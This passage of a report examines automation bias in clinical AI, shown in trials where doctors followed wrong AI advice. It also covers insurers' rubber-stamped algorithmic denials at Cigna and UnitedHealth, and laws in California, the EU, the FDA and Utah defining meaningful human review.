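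Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said it had become less reliable. Average agreement with the statement "I trust the system" fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, so the average participant was still neutral after ten wrong answers in a row.

Thinking first did not help. In the last block, the think-first group averaged 52.1%, while the group that saw the AI's answer first averaged 64.6%. A simple test on the two averages does not rule out chance, but the difference is the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Many in the think-first group had entered a correct answer and then changed it to a wrong one.

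Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants blamed themselves for the disagreements. In the think-first group, confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than trust in the AI did. Blaming themselves was fairly reasonable at the start. If a doctor is right on 80% of recordings, the AI really is right on 96%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the AI will be right in six out of seven disagreements, so she should switch to its answer. The table shows how she fares as the AI gets worse.

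| AI's accuracy | Disagreements expected in ten recordings | AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 0% |

Between the first row and the second, the best policy changes from usually deferring to the AI to usually keeping one's own judgment. The doctor sees only about two more disagreements in ten cases, which she could easily attribute to a difficult batch. Under the procedure that Schlicker and colleagues describe, participants never learned the right answer. Eight disagreements in ten are much harder to attribute to difficult cases, and it is surprising that so few participants concluded that the AI was wrong.

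The experiment tested only one skill, in a laboratory, with no patient to examine and no other test results. Of the 48 participants, 18 were students and 19 were doctors still in training. Experience made no difference to the results, but with only 11 experienced doctors the study could have missed a moderate effect. The AI went from good to useless within 40 recordings, always in the same order. A real fault might affect one group of patients or come and go, which would probably make it harder for a doctor to spot. But a doctor at the bedside has other evidence that could expose the mistake.

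### Wrong advice in other specialties

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
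|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job and still got more than half of these ratings wrong. The percentages exaggerate the danger to patients, though, because a rating one category off counted as an error even if it would not have changed the woman's care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, also cautions that the figures do not apply directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

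The simulated AI was also wrong unusually often, on 30% of the mammograms after the training set. At that error rate, an inexperienced reader whose accuracy drops 60 points on wrong suggestions loses about 18 points overall. If the AI were wrong on 2% of mammograms, the same drop would lower her overall accuracy by just over one point. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports on a more accurate tool, which was wrong in 120 (2.3%) of the 5,264 assessments pathologists made with its help. In 12 assessments (0.2%), the pathologist adopted the AI's error and got wrong a diagnosis they would otherwise have got right. An accurate AI can therefore make a doctor more accurate on average even if she hardly ever catches its mistakes, but in that case her review adds very little safety.

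It also matters whether the AI misses something or raises a false alarm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. A false alarm marks a particular spot, which an expert can examine and dismiss.

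When the AI misses something, it doesn't mark a spot for the reader to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed the readers looked at those cases less often and for less time. The same risk existed in MASAI, where readers could see the AI's scores, though its results suggest that the harm was small or that other benefits outweighed it.

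A chatbot can also give reasons for a wrong answer. In a trial in Lahore, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerve–muscle junction. The advice suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited a muscle test that the case did not mention.

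Physicians offered faulty advice averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered sound advice. The faulty advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if the groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points per affected case. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger. The trial can't show whether the course helped, since everyone took it, or whether a faulty chatbot is worse than none.

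### When a doctor with AI beats the better of the two

Combining a doctor with an AI may be worthwhile even if the AI is sometimes wrong and the doctor sometimes fails to notice. The test is whether the pair does better than the stronger of the two would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, in medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

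The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both by 0.46. Adding a person when the AI was better lowered performance by 0.54 below that of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with another team's experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks.

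| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI advised and a person made the final choice. That person improves on the AI's accuracy only if, when the two disagree, she picks the right side more often than the AI is right. If errors in the hotel task were independent, people picked the right side in about 60% of disagreements, whereas always siding with the AI would have been right in 69%.

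Most of those experiments predate the current chatbots, which more often put doctors in the less favourable group. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose written cases significantly better than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored well above both groups. One suggested explanation was that doctors did not know how to question a chatbot. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 that analysed the case itself, set its diagnoses beside the doctor's in a table, marked where they differed and criticised both.

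The 70 doctors who tried the redesign averaged 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the AI went first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, but its lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant. The redesign closed most of the gap between the doctors and the AI, though the doctors still did not measurably improve on the AI's score.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) was a larger test with a newer model and more realistic cases. It drew on 100 real messages in which a generalist had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Then 101 generalists each wrote management plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Plans lost points for including harmful actions and for omitting beneficial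 ones, with more weight on severe errors.

Doctors did better with AI but still scored lower than many AI systems working alone, mostly because they ignored good advice. They exchanged fewer than two messages with the AI on average and often left its useful suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had included those suggestions, the joint plans would have outscored both the doctors and the AI. Part of the gap may arise because doctors lose credit for routine steps they consider too obvious to write down. But accepting bad suggestions and rejecting good ones can both result from being unable to tell them apart.

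### What written cases leave out

Doctors raise the serious objection that these tests leave out much of their work. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a May 2026 article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, compares such tests to licensing exams, which isolate complex reasoning but do not reflect the breadth or depth of practice. In a written case, somebody has already taken the history, examined the patient and decided which findings to mention, so a good result does not show that the AI could have gathered those findings itself.

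UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a commentary by Adam Rodman, who was a researcher on both the Everett and Wu trials, and fellow doctor Andrew Parsons. They accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at diagnosing written cases. But they argue that choosing a treatment is different, because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and often no answer is correct for everyone. A doctor who will have to answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs those risks differently from a system that faces no consequences.

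This is a good argument for having a doctor decide on treatment with the patient, but a weaker one for having her check the AI's diagnoses, where answers can be right or wrong and the experiments above apply. Parsons and Rodman also say the doctor's ownership of the decision is real only if she "still reasons about the decision". A radiologist whose rating follows the machine's does not meet that condition, even though her name is on the report.

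Responsibility can also push a doctor to agree with an AI even when she has noticed that it is wrong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, while the AI flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she is liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right. She may therefore order the biopsy even if she trusts her own reading of the scan. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who override an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

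### How monitoring wears down skill

The doctors in these experiments had learned their skills without AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that advantage may not last. She was writing about operators in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, but her argument applies wherever people watch a machine do work they used to do themselves.

Engineers automate a process partly because they consider the operator slow or unreliable. They can't automate everything, so they leave her to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which tends to happen in the most difficult situations. Taking over well requires manual skill and a feel for how the process behaves, and people keep these only through regular use. After years of watching, an experienced operator may handle the controls like a beginner. Watching is also hard, and Bainbridge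 pointed to experiments in which even motivated people could not pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened.

The first people to monitor an automated system do fairly well because they learned the job by hand, so its early record is a poor guide to how their successors will cope. Operators also need more deliberate practice as the system becomes more reliable, because they will rarely get any from real failures.

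Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss of skill in doctors. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the video. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared the three months before the AI arrived with the three months after.

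| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without AI, they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused that drop, the effect is large enough to matter, because patients whose doctors find adenomas less often are more likely to develop bowel cancer later.

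The study does not show that using AI eroded the doctors' skill. It compared detection before and after the AI was introduced, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The doctors also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, 74% more than in the earlier one, and hurried doctors find fewer growths. The last row of the table fits that explanation. Trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection, yet the Polish doctors found less with it than they had before it was introduced, which suggests that something else was lowering detection in both later groups. That could still be deskilling, since a doctor with worse habits may move the camera less carefully even when the AI is on. But three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Relaxed attention, which a doctor could presumably correct, may explain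 the drop better than lost skill.

A trial would largely settle the matter if it randomly assigned doctors, rather than dates, to work with or without AI for a year and then tested all the doctors without it.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explaining an AI's answer helps doctors reject it when it is wrong. The study gave 457 clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level when they used an ordinary model with explanations, but fell 11.3 points below it when they used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Adding explanations to the biased model's answers did not significantly reduce this loss. The explanations marked the areas of the chest X-ray that the model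 had used, so doctors still had to judge whether what was there supported the diagnosis.

Written reasoning may give a doctor more to check. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with a chatbot's help. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy the most. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice, perhaps because a list looks thorough but gives no steps to check for errors.

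AI answers with citations have both helped and misled doctors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The next table covers only the cases where following or resisting the AI decided the outcome.

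| What the doctor should have done | No source seemed to support the AI | A source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the AI's correct answer | did so in 17 of 50 (34%) | did so in 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Keep her own correct answer | did so in 23 of 25 (92%) | did so in 8 of 23 (35%) |

The doctors were using the citations sensibly, since the AI was right far more often when its sources supported its answer. But relying on citations left them with almost no protection when a real source appeared to support a wrong answer. They had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, so this is a second experiment in which thinking first gave poor protection against the AI's errors.

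The Everett trial is a third, and it exposed another problem with the procedure. Doctors who gave their own view before seeing the AI's scored 8.9 points lower on final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw the AI's view first. The doctor's view also seems to have influenced the AI's. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% when the AI did. A fairer version would hide the doctor's and the AI's answers from each other until both were final.

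Doctors might also learn when to trust an AI if they found out whether its answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both, the combination did better by 0.30, although that estimate is uncertain. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the results. Hospitals would also struggle to provide this feedback. A dermatologist gets a biopsy result within days, but a radiologist who clears a mammogram may wait two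 years to learn of a cancer.

The clearest success so far came from using coloured lights to show doctors which cases to be suspicious of, something explanations don't do. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a coloured light with an accuracy rating. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

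Three other language models produced the rating, so the physicians were relying on more AI to catch the first model's mistake. That should work well on planted errors, which the other models are unlikely to make, but it will work less well on errors that all the models make, for instance because they learned from the same outdated guideline. The trial tested the light and the benchmark figures together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

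Schlicker and colleagues propose shifting part of the job of detecting AI failures from individual doctors to hospitals and manufacturers, which can monitor many cases at once. In the heart-sound example, the doctor disagrees with the AI on 2.6 of ten recordings when it is working and on 4.4 when its accuracy drops to 60%. She could easily overlook that change. Over 500 recordings, a hospital would see disagreements rise from about 130 to 220, far more than chance would produce. The hospital could count these disagreements only if doctors recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's. Thinking first did not help the participants in the experiment catch the failing AI, but their unaided answers stayed accurate throughout, so comparing them with the AI's answers would have revealed the fault.

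## Insurance denials and the law on what counts as human review

The doctors in those experiments examined every case, but some health insurers have had doctors sign decisions without opening the patient's record. Legislators have begun to decide whether such a signature counts as review. The best-documented example is PxDx, a system at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described it using company records and interviews with former employees.

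### 1.2 seconds a claim

When an American has a blood test, the clinic or laboratory usually bills the patient's insurer, which can refuse to pay if it considers the test medically unnecessary. In many states, a doctor employed by the insurer, called a medical director, must review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Former executives told ProPublica that processing such a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small bills than to question them.

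PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, removed most of that cost. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it would cover each one. Software flags claims that don't match the list, and a medical director signs the denials in batches. According to former employees, the doctors did not open the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Company documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

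Nick van Terheyden, a Cigna customer, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna sent a letter, signed by a medical director, refusing to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which only a test could have shown. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

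Under the test at the start of this report, PxDx had a human in the loop, because the software could not deny a claim on medical grounds until a doctor signed. But a doctor who has not seen the file can judge the denial only by the list that produced it. In terms of the cost rule, she adopts the software's answer every time, so her review cannot lower the error rate.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. That is a fair point, since a wrong denial leaves the patient with a bill rather than an untreated illness. The claim about faster payment is harder to assess, because Cigna could use the same list to approve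 matching claims quickly and to reject the rest. A former executive told ProPublica that Cigna had previously been paying the rejected claims.

The figures for the number and speed of the denials come from Cigna's own records. Former employees said that doctors did not open the files, which Cigna disputes. Neither source shows how many denials were wrong, and a quick denial of an unneeded test may be correct. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said it was meant to stop payment for unneeded or even harmful care.

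Patients have sued Cigna over PxDx in a federal court in California. Under Judge Dale A. Drozd's *Minute Order* (2026), they had until 15 October 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a class of customers. Cigna has until 23 December to oppose the request.

### How caseload limits review

A reviewer's caseload limits how long she can spend on each case. One Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, she would have had 9.5 seconds for each claim. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds per case, the denials would have taken her about 40 hours, or one working week.

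The next table shows how many doctors Cigna would have needed for 300,000 denials in two months, if each doctor worked 320 hours.

| Time per claim | Claims per doctor per hour | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 8 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 78 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 234 |

Muney told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more medical directors. The table supports his point about hiring, but a short review might have cost little compared with what the denials saved. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nerves to the list, and estimated that this would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a doctor had spent five minutes on each, the reviews would have taken 1,483 hours a year, less than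 one full-time job. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, that is about $300,000, an eighth of the saving.

This calculation leaves out obtaining the patient's records, which a doctor would need for a five-minute review. The full process costs a few hundred dollars, so Cigna would have spent more on each denial than the $135 it saved. It had been paying for all of these nerve tests without review, and it chose to start denying some of them without opening the files.

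The cost rule assumes that whoever pays for the review also bears the cost of mistakes. Cigna pays for the review, but patients bear most of the cost of a wrong denial, so an insurer might not pay for a real review even when one is worth having. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, if every appeal against a wrong $350 denial succeeds, Cigna pays an average of $17.50 of the $350 it owed, and patients pay the other $332.50.

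Because each claim is small, one could reasonably argue that no doctor needs to be involved. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, already use software to block wrongly coded claims automatically, though not to refuse payment on medical grounds. An insurer could ask legislators to allow automatic denials for cheap tests, with an easy appeal to a doctor who opens the file. Patients would then at least know that no doctor had judged their case, whereas a letter signed by a doctor implies that one has and may discourage them from appealing.

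### The lawsuit over nH Predict

nH Predict affects larger sums and patients who are still being treated. The program estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, which manages such care for Medicare Advantage plans. These are private plans through which many older Americans receive their Medicare benefits.

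The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurance critic Wendell Potter writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The suit, filed in November 2023, alleges that the company used nH Predict's estimates in place of doctors' judgement to end coverage for him and others.

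UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, work with patients and facilities, and can approve coverage but not deny it. When a coordinator cannot establish that care is necessary, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the patient's information. Only medical directors can deny coverage. The company says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict, and that coordinators use the program to plan patients' discharge and to help choose when to review whether a stay is still necessary.

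If each works 1,920 hours a year, 122 doctors could spend half an hour on each of about 470,000 cases a year, so the number of doctors is not by itself evidence of rubber-stamping. Whether they had that long depends on how many cases they received.

Both sides could also be partly right. A program that helps set the review date influences when a patient risks losing coverage, even if the doctor who decides never sees its estimate. Suppose the estimate is 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 17. A later review might have found the patient already home. The doctor's judgement would be independent, but the program would have affected which patients' cases she reviewed.

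The evidence so far varies in strength.

| Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| nH Predict estimates how long patients will stay | UnitedHealth's own account |
| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019 | A 2024 Senate investigation, cited by the court |
| In 2023 naviHealth aimed to keep stays within 1% of the program's estimate | Internal documents reported by the news site STAT |
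| UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors to deny coverage | The plaintiffs' allegation, which UnitedHealth denies |
| The program has a 90% error rate | The plaintiffs' inference from appeals |

The rise in denials is consistent with the allegation but doesn't prove it, because naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time as its software. The 1% target is more troubling because 1% of a 20-day stay is about five hours, which leaves a coordinator almost no room to disagree with the estimate. The target would be looser if managers applied it to the average of many stays, because a longer stay could then offset a shorter one. According to Potter, staff who missed the target risked discipline.

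The "90% error rate" is the most widely repeated of these figures, but also the weakest. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would appeal about 20 of every 10,000 denials and win about 18. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so those 20 are a poor sample of the 9,980 that nobody appealed.

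Figures for all Medicare Advantage plans are somewhat more informative. Potter reports that the plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. At least 300,000 denials, nearly one in ten, were reversed. Some reversals may reflect documents the insurer received only on appeal. Reviewing each of the 3.2 million denials for 15 minutes would take about 420 full-time doctors across the industry, so the number of cases alone would not make real review impractical.

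The court has not ruled on whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's insurance documents told customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining question is whether the company kept that promise, so the trial may depend on who made the decisions, and only indirectly on whether they were medically sound.

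In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over evidence relevant to this question, covering how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how managers evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw the program. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. This limit is sensible because targets and caseloads are probably better evidence of the quality of the doctors' review than the code is.

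The plaintiffs argue in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that customers overpaid for their insurance, because their premiums covered a promised review process and they would not have paid as much had they known that nH Predict would replace it. According to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), a magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth on 1 September to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the request to sue as a class and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may move, because the magistrate judge also asked both sides to propose extensions.

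### What other rules ask of the reviewer

State legislators have acted without waiting for the trials. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that state legislatures received more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026. By the end of July, 22 states had enacted 33 of them. *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a shift from general AI laws towards rules for insurers' coverage decisions.

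California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use software when they assess claims. But only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may decide medical necessity, according to *The AI Landscape* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signs a batch without opening the files cannot do that. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its list is too simple to be AI. However, the law sets no minimum time for a review, so a doctor who opens a file for ten seconds might claim to have considered it.

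A similar federal rule applies to Medicare Advantage. According to Hooper Lundy, insurers may use AI to assist with coverage decisions but must base each decision about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. Insurers may therefore consider an estimate drawn from similar patients, but may not use it as the reason for a denial.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on both the company that makes a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires makers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Dennstädt,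 Hastings and colleagues (2026) analyse this article for hospitals in *The EU AI Act*. Violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Requiring "support" should matter most for overloaded reviewers, because a hospital that gives a doctor 3,000 cases an hour is not adequately supporting her. Requiring awareness of automation bias probably achieves less, because doctors in the experiments described earlier followed wrong advice even after training in how to evaluate AI.

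These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including many medical devices. Hospitals may need the extra time, since Dennstädt and colleagues cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready.

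Article 14 might not have covered PxDx. The Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and software that only looks up claims in a list written by people arguably doesn't do that. A law that applies only to more sophisticated software can miss simple software whose decisions people barely review.

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates medical software also depends partly on whether clinicians can check it. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency applies these conditions. A program that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and patient data behind its advice may qualify, but one that gives only a risk score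 from an unexplained model probably does not. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify even if clinicians can review the basis for its output, so the mammography programs described earlier remain devices.

This test gives companies a good reason to show their software's reasoning, but it requires only that a clinician be able to check the advice. It does not ensure that she has time to check it or that checking would reveal an error. The 2026 guidance also relaxed the FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. The agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In those cases the clinician has no alternatives on the screen to compare, so catching an error depends even more on whether she examines the reasoning.

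### Utah's draft law

A draft law on clinical AI from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy would go further than these rules in defining what a reviewer must do. The Office prepared the draft with state representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 legislative session and published it on 24 November 2026. It calls the text "not set in stone" and has asked for comments. Nonalgorithmic sets out the draft's main provisions.

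The draft divides clinical AI into three classes according to what happens before a clinician decides:

- An assistive system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed clinician makes an "affirmative decision".
- A directive system follows an approved protocol and acts first, so a clinician can review the action only afterwards.
- An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses, gives treatment or prescribes drugs, and no clinician meaningfully reviews its output.

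Companies could run directive and autonomous systems in Utah only under a temporary agreement with the state, and would be audited regularly. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot already runs under such an agreement. IDx-DR, an eye-screening program whose diagnoses no clinician checks, would seem to count as autonomous unless legislators exempt FDA-authorised devices.

The draft defines meaningful review as one in which a licensed clinician evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft also lists five practices that do not count. This list is its most useful part, because companies could describe almost any of the five as human oversight.

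The draft covers clinical care rather than insurance claims, but Cigna's process is a good test of the definition. The table treats the denial as the output and relies on former Cigna employees' account.

| Practice that does not count as meaningful review | Does it describe PxDx? |
|---|---|
| Checking only a sample of outputs | No. A doctor signed every denial |
| Checking after the output has reached the patient | No. The doctor signed before Cigna sent the letter |
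| Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete | Yes, in effect. Without the file, the doctor could confirm little else |
| Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it | No. The denial waited for a signature |
| Review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information | Yes, on all three counts |

PxDx would fail because matching one excluded practice is enough. The exclusion for overloaded or uninformed clinicians applies most clearly. PxDx avoids the three practices that concern which outputs a person checks and when, so a law that required only a signature on every case before the decision took effect would have allowed it to continue unchanged.

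That exclusion will also be the hardest to enforce, because somebody has to decide how much time is too little, and the answer depends on the task. A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms an hour, the rate assumed in the Swedish trial, spends 72 seconds on each and finds most of the cancers, but 72 seconds would be far too short to decide whether a 91-year-old with a broken leg can safely go home. Instead of setting a single minimum, a regulator could ask each hospital to time its clinicians on a sample of cases without AI and investigate when reviews with AI take a small fraction of that time. Some reduction would be legitimate, since hospitals often use the software to save time.

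Clinicians may also find it harder to get information about predictive tools. The draft would require hospitals to get details of how a tool was built and how well it performs before using it. But from 28 December, a federal rule will no longer require certified health-record systems to disclose these details, according to Nonalgorithmic. Hospitals would have to get them from vendors themselves.

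The draft would also require each hospital to record which version of each tool it runs, which patients it is used on, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review that output, who is told if the tool fails, and who is legally responsible for the failure. It would bar hospitals from making employment conditional on using a tool. That would protect a clinician who refuses to use a tool, but would probably do less for one who uses it and is penalised by her manager for disagreeing with it, as staff at naviHealth reportedly feared.

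### Liability for following or overriding the AI

Suppose an AI misreads a scan, the radiologist accepts its answer and the patient sues. Under Utah's draft, the court would presume that the radiologist met the standard of care if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable clinician would have caught the error. The hospital and the developer would get no such protection for how they selected, configured or monitored the system.

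The draft sets stricter rules for systems that act before a clinician reviews their output. It treats whoever controls such a system as a health-care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. Those in control include the developer and anyone else with the practical ability to configure or disable the system. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them, and the agreement with the state could not waive this liability.

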